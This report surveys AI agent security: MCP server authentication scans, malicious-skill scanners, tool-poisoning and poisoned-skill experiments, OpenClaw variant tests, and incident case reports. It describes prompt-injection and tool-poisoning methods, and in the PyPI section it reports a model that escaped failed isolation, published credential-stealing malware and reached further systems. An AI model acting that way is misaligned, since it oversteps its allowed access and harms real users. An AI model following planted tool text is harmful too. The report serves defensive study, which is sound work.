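Two studies measured how many MCP servers on the public internet require a login. One found that 40.55% had no authentication, and the other found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in to a service and give an application limited access without sharing a password. A server without OAuth may still use a simpler method, such as an API key or a fixed token, which is a secret string that the client sends with its requests.

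Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the larger study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each the opening message of an MCP connection. This confirmed 7,973 live servers, and a manual check of 100 found one that wasn't an MCP server. Of the confirmed servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

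In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including software registries, MCP directories and certificate logs, in four runs between July 15 and 24, 2026, and confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla then tested 414 of them with a program that called their tools and monitored the responses, and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth layer.

The headline figures answer different questions. A server protected by an API key counts as authenticated in the 40.55% figure but as lacking OAuth in the 91.8% figure. Both studies contain enough data to put the same question to each:

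| Question | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 (July 21 run) |
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

Under the same definition, the study with the more alarming headline has the smaller share of completely open servers. Padilla counted 106 among the 464 servers confirmed on July 21, or about 23%. The paper later calls 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which is wrong.

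The definitions don't explain the whole gap, because 69.55% is still well below 91.8%. The rest probably comes from how Padilla chose the servers. The test program needed a successful opening exchange, and the study left out servers that answered with an authentication error, so a server that requires a login first had little chance of inclusion. The two studies also used different sources at different times, and the MCP specification was changing. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version had no authentication requirements for remote servers, and OAuth became the required framework for logins over HTTP in March 2025.

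A missing login isn't always a flaw, since a server that offers public weather forecasts may not need one. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. These were only about 5% of the OAuth servers they had found. They tested only servers that let any client register automatically, and excluded those they couldn't connect to or that were behind company access controls, so the result may not hold for the other OAuth servers.

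Padilla also found 687 tools, across all 640 servers, that appeared to offer a shell without asking for credentials. This is probably the most worrying number in either study, but it is based on the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. A server might also run in a throwaway container, where a shell gives access to very little. The firmest result is the 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla checked by hand and reported to maintainers. Of these, 19 were public when the paper came out. One server passed search text into a database query unchecked. Another would fetch any address a caller supplied, and Padilla inferred from an 11.9-second delay that it could reach the cloud provider's internal credentials service. The delay is weak evidence of that, because it can also mean that a connection timed out, but the server did fail to check the address.

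Of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone on July 24. Padilla attributes this to preview versions, restarts, developers' laptops going offline and automated tests that start a server and then shut it down. Some of the disappearances may come from the measurement, because the scanner's yield seems to have varied a lot between runs. Between July 18 and July 21, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the number of candidates rose by only 13%.

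If the churn is real, attackers have less time to find a short-lived server, but researchers also have less time to warn its owner. The same code can also reappear at another address with the flaw intact. The servers that Padilla rated critical were more persistent. Only nine of 41 (22%) disappeared over the same three days.

### Scans of source code and skills

Scans of source code can cover servers that never go online, but they are more prone to false alarms. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran automated code checkers on 222 public repositories of MCP servers written in Python. In 191 of them (86.0%), the checkers matched at least one entry in a standard list of programming weaknesses. The paper describes many of these weaknesses as exploitable, but a match only marks code that someone should check. In the OpenClaw test described earlier, only three of 25 sampled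 warnings identified a real problem. The risk scores in *MCP-in-SoS* do little to separate real problems from false alarms, because they combine general ratings for each type of weakness with how often it appears, and no one attacked the servers to confirm that the weaknesses were exploitable.

Skills need a different kind of scanner. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a scan of 134,934 skills from the marketplaces LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. The detector uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some parts of a text more weight than others. An instruction has to attract the model's attention to take over an agent, so a small model first picks out the five passages of each skill that attract the most. A larger model then judges whether any of them is malicious. For comparison, the larger model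 also read every skill in full.

Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand, without relying on the passages the detector had picked.

| Verdict | Skills | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 | 36% |
| Security-testing tool, offensive by design | 80 | 22% |
| False alarm | 27 | 8% |
| Disputed after review | 121 | 34% |

The paper reports a precision of 83%, which implies that 17% of the flags were false alarms. That calculation uses only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms, leaving out more than half of the skills that people reviewed. If only confirmed malicious skills count as correct flags, the precision is 36%. The disputed third is a serious obstacle for any marketplace that wants to automate this work, since two people with security experience could not agree on those skills even after seeing the full text. Several of the false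 alarms were skills that warn users about malware.

The 131 malicious skills amount to about one in a thousand, but the detector certainly missed some. In a laboratory test with harmful instructions planted in 21 skills, it caught 11. The marketplace results allow a rough estimate of how many it missed there. The detector found 109 of the 131, reading in full found 81, and 59 turned up both ways. If the two methods missed skills independently, the total would be about

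109 × 81 / 59 ≈ 150

Both methods used the same judge model, so they probably missed some of the same skills, and the true number is probably higher. Neither method was designed to catch malicious code in a skill's separate scripts.

Other scans have produced much larger figures, mostly because they count something else.

| Scan | Skills | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 0.1% |
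| Koi Security, early 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious | 12% |
| January 2026 study | 42,447 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| ClawHub's three scanners, June 2026 | 61,990 | Flagged by at least one scanner | 39% |

The Koi Security figure comes from what *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a first audit of ClawHub, carried out around a coordinated campaign to fill that marketplace with malicious skills. The 26.1% comes from a study cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and includes skills whose developers may have meant no harm. Even a count of confirmed malicious skills depends on how much time reviewers have. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 on ClawHub, counting renamed copies separately, but the researchers stopped there because they couldn't review every flag.

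The last row of the table comes from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which studied the scanners that ClawHub itself uses. Together, the three scanners flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446 of them. Two experienced reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Depending on the scanner, 25% to 49% of its flags were false alarms, and it caught only 22% to 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers would also have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Their standard was a concern worth a human review, which is much broader than malice. The review's results apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose exact version the researchers could match.

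Results for the same scanner can vary widely between studies. Etteib and colleagues found that Cisco's skill scanner caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of 13 harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a language model to the scanner increased those false alarms to 40. The two studies used different samples, and the second set its own cut-off for how many alerts made a skill count as malicious.

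The maintainers of a large library of research skills, described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), checked all 33 findings that a scanner had rated critical and concluded that none was real. A common cause of false alarms was a skill that read its own access key and sent it to its own service, which is how many online services work. The maintainers had an interest in this conclusion, but they did accept and fix a different finding from the same scan.

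### What the counts leave out

OpenClaw's 470 advisories in eleven weeks can't be compared directly with the whole MCP ecosystem's 24 CVE records in fourteen months, because advisories and CVE records aren't the same thing. For OpenClaw alone, Li, Shu and colleagues cite public trackers that had more than 100 advisories and more than ten CVE records by April 2026. They describe nine new entries in four days in March as the peak of disclosure, but the larger collection of 470 advisories averaged more than nine a day in late February.

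The totals also depend on how much attention researchers pay. OpenClaw's first version, called Clawdbot, came out in November 2025. The project was renamed OpenClaw on January 29, 2026, and gained 60,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-hosting site GitHub within days. The advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected begin on January 31. Some of the flaws had been in the code for several releases but were recorded as vulnerabilities only after people looked for them. Padilla, working alone for about ten weeks, filed almost three times as many advisories about MCP servers as there are records in the MCP dataset.

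Xiong and Zhang counted 2,151 code changes to OpenClaw in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026. A rise in advisories could come from mistakes in this much larger volume of new code or from researchers paying more attention. Telling the two causes apart would require knowing how many hours researchers spent looking for vulnerabilities, which these records don't include.

Imprecise dates make trends harder to see. He and colleagues had only a year for 20 of the 24 MCP records, and their software dated those January 1. Their chart therefore shows large peaks in January 2025 and January 2026 that can't be trusted. Counted by year, 17 records are from 2025 and seven are from the first two months of 2026. That could be an acceleration, but the numbers are small, and a fair test would also have to account for any rise in CVE records for software in general.

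The biggest gap is still the models themselves, whose weaknesses rarely fit the format of an advisory. He et al. deliberately separate prompt injection and tool poisoning from the software flaws they count. In the OpenClaw collection, the context window and the connection to the model provider account for only 13 of 470 advisories. Comparing models with the software around them therefore requires experiments that test both.

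## Controlled experiments with malicious tools: is it the model or the framework that resists?

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the largest experiment that varies both the model and the framework. They tested 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 setups, most of them frameworks. Attack success rates were between 23% and 26% in nine of the 12 setups, but ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% across models. In this experiment, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. In tests of finished agents, some of which have their own security checks, the surrounding software matters much more.

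### How the experiment worked

Each run connected an agent to two MCP servers. The benign server offered five working tools, three for files and two for web requests. The malicious server offered tools containing the attacker's text, usually in their descriptions. The agent could also read a folder containing a fake secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task and recorded whether the attacker's text got it to do something else, such as sending the secret to an outside address.

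The researchers ran a separate web server at that address and logged every request it received, so they could confirm a leak without relying on the framework's own records. Earlier MCP benchmarks had mostly checked whether the model produced a matching tool call, not whether the call ran.

A run counted as a success for the attacker if a request reached the receiver or if the agent carried out a suspicious tool call, for example one containing the receiver's address. The 2,113 successes fall into three tiers of evidence:

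| Strongest evidence | Successes | Share of successes | Share of scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the receiver | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the receiver without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made the call, but nothing reached the receiver | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

In 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which logged the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290, the agent read a planted file, which involves no network traffic. The row is therefore not a list of failed attacks, but the rate of confirmed theft is still 2.8%, not 22.9%.

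The 2,113 successes are 22.9% of the 9,215 scored runs. The full grid has 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 runs, but the researchers skipped 268, most of them with GPT-5.5, which some frameworks couldn't support. Another 237 ended in errors such as service failures and rate limits. Counting every error as a success would raise the rate to 24.9%. When the researchers repeated the grid, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

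### Frameworks and models compared

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| Eight other frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex | 23.4% to 26.1% |
| No framework | 25.3% |
| smolagents | 34.4% |

The "no framework" row is a baseline in which the test program called each model directly. Shaikh and Montaruli count it among their nine "core frameworks", although it is probably their most useful comparison. The other eight, all popular frameworks, did about as well as this baseline. The researchers also read the code of all 11 frameworks and found that each one passes tool descriptions to the model without checking their content.

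Attack success rates differed widely between models. Attacks succeeded in 245 of 493 runs with Amazon's Nova Pro (49.7%) and in two of 465 with Claude Fable 5 (0.4%). Anthropic's three newest models in the test were all below 2%, compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But newer models aren't always safer. The rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3.

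A low rate doesn't always mean that a model resisted, because the study didn't measure whether the agents could do the harmless tasks. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6% in all nine core setups and Gemma 3's was 4.1%, possibly because these models hardly used the tools. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted is stronger, since 223 of its 522 resistant runs contain an explicit refusal that cites the poisoned description. Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it, since in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the output labelled the text a prompt injection but still included the harmful call.

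Averages across models also hide some effects of the framework. The gap between a model's best and worst of the nine core setups had a median of 10.2 percentage points. Much of that could be chance, because about 6.5% of runs changed verdict when the researchers repeated the grid. With 45 scenarios per pairing, that much randomness would produce a gap of roughly eight points even among identical frameworks. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 36.5 points is too large to be chance, so the framework did matter for that model.

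### Two accidental defences

Pydantic AI did better than most because it does not allow two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of an honest tool, so the setup failed before the model received anything. These failures account for 250 of Pydantic AI's resistant runs. Without them, it resisted in 123 of 492 runs (25.0%), the same rate as the other frameworks.

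AG2's rate is low because the part of the program that runs tools rarely completed the outgoing calls, though the models still produced them. AG2 may have been bad at running tools in this test, but it's impossible to tell because its performance on ordinary tasks wasn't measured. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for its security on this basis.

The frameworks might have differed more if the researchers had not worked around how some of them handle duplicate tool names. In five frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the standard connectors fail or drop a tool when two tools share a name, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. That was a reasonable way to get the tests to run, but it may have removed an accidental protection much like Pydantic AI's in 14 of the 45 scenarios.

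The framework can also make things worse. With smolagents, the model writes Python code that calls the tools instead of filling in a structured tool call. The researchers suggest that safety training on structured tool definitions doesn't carry over well to this format, which would explain the 34.4%, but they didn't test that separately.

The frameworks let the hostile text through, and in most setups the model was the only barrier. This makes the frameworks very exposed entry points for attacks. But the experiment can't show how much protection a framework could add, because none of these frameworks tried to inspect the text.

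### Scanning tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli therefore built a simple scanner that a framework could run when a server first connects. It looked for wording that gives orders, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers, a false-positive rate of 7.2%.

The check for orders made all 20 detections. It also caused most of the false alarms, because legitimate descriptions contain orders too. Six of the nine wrongly flagged descriptions contained an order to use a different tool from the same server, which is useful advice. Someone with 50 tools could expect three or four false warnings at this rate. In the 25 missed scenarios, the malicious text was either outside the description, for instance in a tool's output, or worded in a way that the patterns didn't cover. Some scenarios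 succeed far more often than others, so rejecting 44% of the scenarios wouldn't necessarily prevent 44% of successful attacks.

Scanners for skills have similar trouble. In *SkillJect* (2026), four of them were 53.1% to 65.0% accurate on poisoned skills. Cisco's scanner, whose results varied widely between the studies in the previous section, scored 63.8%. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a benchmark in which rule-based scanners caught only 21% to 35% of prompt injections and similar attacks, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%. However, an attacker can write text intended to fool such a detector.

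### Why vendors rejected the reports

The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | A server changes a tool after approval | The host application should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Unchecked content from MCP servers | The library should pass on the information exactly as it arrives |
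| LangChain | Tool arguments skip a format check | The library works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A server changes a tool's definition | The attacker must already control the server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other service |

LangChain replied to the first of the two reports it received by saying, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The company deepset did agree to explain the risk better in its documentation. Microsoft's answer was about AutoGen, a separate project from AG2, so it doesn't concern any framework in the main experiment.

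Microsoft's argument is fairly strong for servers on the user's own machine, as both servers in the experiment were, because a malicious local server could read the secret file itself, without involving a model. The argument is much weaker for a remote server, which normally can reach the user's files only through the agent. Tool descriptions from remote servers arrive in the same format, so the attack should work in much the same way, but the researchers didn't test this.

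Each answer makes some sense for the organisation that gave it. Together, they leave defence to host applications, to users who mostly can't audit a server, and to models whose providers don't guarantee any level of resistance. The counts in the previous section probably exclude weaknesses rejected in this way.

### Poisoned skills in coding agents

Coding agents are a better test of what the software around a model can contribute, because many have permission checks or sandboxes. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, generated 1,070 malicious skills and tested them on eight combinations of four agents and five models. They put the harmful code in the examples and configuration templates of each skill's documentation. The attack worked when an agent reused an example without checking what the code did.

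Depending on the combination, the agent at least wrote the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of runs, and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%. With the same skills rewritten as open instructions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 never ran the harmful code. Three models ran in both Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source agent that relied on the model's own judgement:

| Model | Harmful code ran in Claude Code | Harmful code ran in OpenHands |
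|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

The last figure is too low because 64.5% of the MiniMax runs in OpenHands crashed or timed out, and the study counts those as failed attacks. The harmful code ran in 72% of the runs that finished.

Qu and colleagues conclude that a strongly trained model makes the agent's own protections almost redundant. They note that only five skills that Sonnet 4.6 had refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But Sonnet's overall execution rate rose more than fourfold there. Most of the additional cases must be skills for which Sonnet had written the harmful code in Claude Code without running it. An agent's permission checks should affect whether code runs after the model has written it, but the two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those checks.

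The makers of these agents were more receptive than the framework vendors. They confirmed all four vulnerabilities the team reported and fixed two. OpenHands added a warning to its prompt that code repository content is untrusted, which stopped the three attacks that had worked before. The agent makers may have been more receptive because a coding agent is a finished product whose maker decides what it can do by default, while a library leaves that decision to other developers.

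*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) varied only the coding agent, keeping the model and project the same. The project's setup instructions told the agent to install a package from an untrusted source.

| Model | Untrusted source | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in GitHub's Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A server on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
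| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An outside website | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Neither agent was safer overall. The researchers attribute Claude Code's result to a pause before each command, and Copilot's to security guidance in its system prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison swaps the whole agent, so it can't isolate the effect of either feature. If they're right about Copilot, the software helped by changing what the model read, which makes it hard to separate the model's resistance from the framework's.

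Some failures did not depend on which agent was paired with which model. In 270 runs across nine combinations, no agent refused to install a package version with a published vulnerability. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. No agent looked the version up in a vulnerability database first, a check that ordinary code could do for any model.

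Two further experiments have much higher headline rates. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built 202 pairs, each combining a task with a malicious instruction inside a skill, and reported success rates of up to 80%. Many of the instructions are harmful only in some settings. For example, copying each document to an outside server could be a company's normal backup or a theft, so the researchers added a written policy that permitted or forbade it. According to *SkillSecurer*, the rates on this benchmark ranged from 7–17% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 57–83% for Google's Gemini models.

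Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested 2,826 skills on two agents that approved every action automatically. Attacks succeeded in about 96% of runs with Gemini CLI and in 72% to 74% with Qwen Code. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in 1.99% of runs. Each agent used a different model, so the difference in success rates could come from the model or the framework.

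Qu and colleagues found that harmful code ran in 4.2% of runs with Gemini CLI. That test used an older Gemini model and different skills, and the studies also define success differently. Yang and colleagues also counted runs in which the agent only said it would run the command. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned code repositories, counted data theft only when the attacker's server recorded it. Rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking agents.

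### OpenClaw and its variants

Many agents resemble OpenClaw, and some were built specifically to be safer. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, four similar agents and two coding agents on 330 cases. In the cases below, text in a file or on a web page was meant to make the agent save a malicious instruction in its memory, settings or skills, where it would affect later tasks.

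| Agent | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7% | 62.0% | 54.7% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Nanobot | 52.7% | 56.7% | 69.3% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| NemoClaw | 37.3% | 60.0% | not tested | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 11.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| SeClaw | 9.3% | 6.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 52.8% |

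Here the software mattered more than the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the agent moved the attack success rate from 62.0% to 6.0%, while the four models in OpenClaw differed by less than 27 points. NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw were designed for security, but with most models NemoClaw was only slightly more resistant than OpenClaw. SeClaw protected against attacks but left many tasks unfinished. ZeroClaw finished far more, and with Sonnet 4.5 it completed 75.3% of ordinary tasks, almost the same as OpenClaw's 76.0%. However, ZeroClaw's protection was much weaker with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

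The test was somewhat unfair to OpenClaw because Li and colleagues kept only cases that had worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This selection inflates the success rate for that pairing and probably for OpenClaw in general. It can't easily explain the results for ZeroClaw and SeClaw, though, because Nanobot wasn't used to select the cases either and still did about as badly as OpenClaw.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had a larger effect than the framework. Across 120 scenarios in OpenClaw, attack success rates ranged from 40.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% with GPT-5.1. With Sonnet, the rate was 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Several of the percentages for those two frameworks can't come from the stated 40 cases per type of attack but could come from 24, so the researchers may have run fewer cases there. Either way, the 8.6-point difference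 between OpenClaw and Nanobot could be due to chance. The results by type of attack are probably more useful. On average, malicious skills succeeded in 69.4% of cases, emails in 60.5% and web pages in 38.4%, which suggests that models give more weight to text that looks like part of their own setup.

Developers of commercial versions of OpenClaw often change the model and the software together. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five variants with 205 risky instructions. Overall success rates ranged from 16.0% for MaxClaw to 54.9% for QClaw, but most of the products ran different models. Two comparisons separate the effects of model and software more clearly. Switching OpenClaw from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi K2.5 raised the number of successes from 40 to 50. Moving Kimi K2.5 from OpenClaw to KimiClaw, a cloud service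 built on OpenClaw, raised successes from 50 to 84.

Most of these cases test something different, because the risky request came directly from the user. Many of the requests are also ones an administrator might make, such as listing a computer's network connections. An agent that does what its user asks will score badly on these cases, even if it would ignore the same request in a stranger's web page.

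### Fixed attacks and ordinary flaws

Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, each with a single user request. They based the scenarios on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks and could look more resistant than they are. Li and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time on two older benchmarks, but more than 60% of the time on the new cases in OpenClaw. The new cases use a different kind of agent as well as new wording, so familiarity isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

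The rates in this section don't cover attackers who study one product and keep changing the attack until it works. Even modest variation helps an attacker. When Schmotz and colleagues tried each of their most obviously harmful instructions five times, changing the skill, the task or the position of the text, more than half of the instructions worked at least once against most models. The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 is an average over fixed attacks, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

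The main experiment also measured only one harm, data leaks, and tested only one kind of attack, text that works only if the model follows it. It did not test ordinary bugs in a framework's code, so an agent with OpenClaw's display-name flaw could pass all 45 scenarios if its model was good enough at resisting such text.

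## Case reports: attacks and disclosures in which review was passed or bypassed

The researchers in these experiments planted the malicious tools themselves. Outside a laboratory, an attacker first has to get past whatever the user relies on, such as a marketplace's review, a publisher's name or a pinned version. Attackers have done this to real users several times, and in other cases researchers showed that it was possible.

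### The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

One of the best-documented attacks took place on October 29, 2026, in the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code. The marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, an open registry, and serves copies of them from a cache. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into the cache. Open VSX never had the altered files, so no review by the registry could have caught them.

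Neither the cache nor the editor seems to have compared the cached files with the originals. If either had checked each file against a fingerprint (a short string computed from the file's contents) supplied by Open VSX, the altered copies would have failed the check, unless the attacker could change the fingerprints too. Cursor's account doesn't mention such a check.

The attack began with an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, which gave access to a store of traces, or records of coding agents' sessions. A few traces still contained credentials. An agent's prompt contains every file it has read, so its traces can easily contain secrets. Those credentials let the attacker into some of Cursor's online services, which held more credentials. One of the stolen credentials gave access to the marketplace cache.

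Cursor's *Security notice* says the altered extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. The break-in behind it lasted much longer. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks found unauthorised use of its internal credentials on October 6, more than three weeks earlier. By its own account, Cursor also detected the intruder before the malicious upload, but it gives no date. Cursor then deactivated the Fireworks key and began replacing credentials, but on October 29 the attacker still had at least one working credential.

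At most 5,000 users received the altered extension. It sent the attacker details such as the machine's name, the user's name and the names (but not the values) of environment variables, which often hold access keys. It also tried to set up lasting remote access, but errors in the attacker's code made this fail unless Cursor was running with administrator rights, which is rare. Without those errors the harm could have been much worse, and the marketplace's defences did little to limit it.

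Cursor removed the files, shut down the whole marketplace while rebuilding it, and got the attacker's server taken offline. In its first notice, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 of the extension and reported no evidence that other versions were affected. At 11:30 am the next day, it added version 2.1.312 in a revised notice, also published in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*. It also reassigned to 2.1.312 the fingerprint it had first given for the Windows copy of 2.1.313, so a company that had searched its Windows machines by that fingerprint alone could have missed 2.1.313. The notice's simpler test, checking for a key the attacker had left behind, worked for both versions.

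Other Fireworks customers were affected. According to David, Uber said that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Notion said the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI.

### Stolen tokens and unclaimed names

Open VSX had its own security problem a year before the Cursor incident. Users of a registry trust the publisher's name on an extension, but the registry only checks for a publishing token, a secret string that lets its holder release extensions under that name. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) reports that the security company Wiz found tokens developers had accidentally left in public code repositories. The foundation, which runs Open VSX, confirmed that someone could have used a small number of them to publish or modify extensions. It was also dealing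 with reports of related malicious activity involving some extensions.

Attackers sometimes don't need a token because they can register a trusted name that nobody has claimed. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports a finding by the security company Koi about Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae. These editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, but many of those extensions didn't exist on Open VSX, the registry the editors used. Anyone who registered one of the missing names could have had the editors recommend their extension to users. Nobody had checked that each recommended name existed on Open VSX and belonged to the same publisher there.

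### Malicious packages on PyPI

Python developers get most of their libraries from PyPI, a public registry. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises two cases from 2026 in which a malicious package reached real systems through PyPI.

Mandiant, a security company, reported the first case in September. An attacker took over an active session of an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant then recommended a malicious package. The recommendation was trusted, and no check of the package itself stopped its installation. The package stole access tokens, repository secrets and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a program that copies itself, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm also infected a package the company published, causing a second round of infections.

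Worms of this family, called Shai-Hulud, have also added commands to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, so that the malware runs again whenever a session starts or a folder opens. Removing the malicious package doesn't remove those commands, so a company cleaning up after an attack has to inspect those settings as well as its list of packages.

In the second case, the malware came from an AI model, not a human attacker. In July, Anthropic disclosed that models in some of its cybersecurity tests had reached the real internet because isolation had failed. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. The model created the package with code that stole credentials and published it on PyPI. Its reasoning included the point that publishing real malware would be wrong, but also the assumption that the environment was simulated.

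The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get into further systems. PyPI's defences then removed the package. An hour was long enough for automated systems to run code that nobody had read, but with a short waiting period before installation, the package would have been removed before they could install it.

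### Plugin4Shell: the agents didn't check the pinned version

Version pinning should protect users against changes made to a plugin after review. A plugin marketplace can pin a plugin to a Git commit, a saved state of its code with its own 40-character identifier. Someone reviews that commit, and users trust their agent to install exactly that commit. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes pinned installations as immune to later changes in the repository.

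AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, showed that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked what they had received. Git can also look up code by names that the repository's owner chooses, and in some cases such a name took priority over the commit. Whoever controlled the repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to hold. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the remedy is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

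AIR, a security company, found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. How long users had been exposed before that is unclear. The latest status for each agent comes from Digital Matters, which compared AIR's report with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

| Agent | Fixed in | Status on September 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released June 16; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
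| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fixed version | No fix reported or found in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | No fixed version | Google is retiring it for most users and won't patch it |

AIR says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, a figure that reflects how many people use these products. Far fewer were in practical danger, because the attacker had to control the repository of a plugin the victim already had or was about to install, for instance by stealing the maintainer's account. AIR also notes that a marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only hosts that reject misleading names, which in effect means only GitHub. Plugins hosted on GitHub must therefore have been safe from that version in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw, which this restriction wouldn't have prevented.

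Whether the attack is "zero-click" also depends on settings. Trent says that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything. This is too broad for Claude Code, whose default doesn't cover community and third-party marketplaces. Users of those marketplaces would normally have had to start the update themselves.

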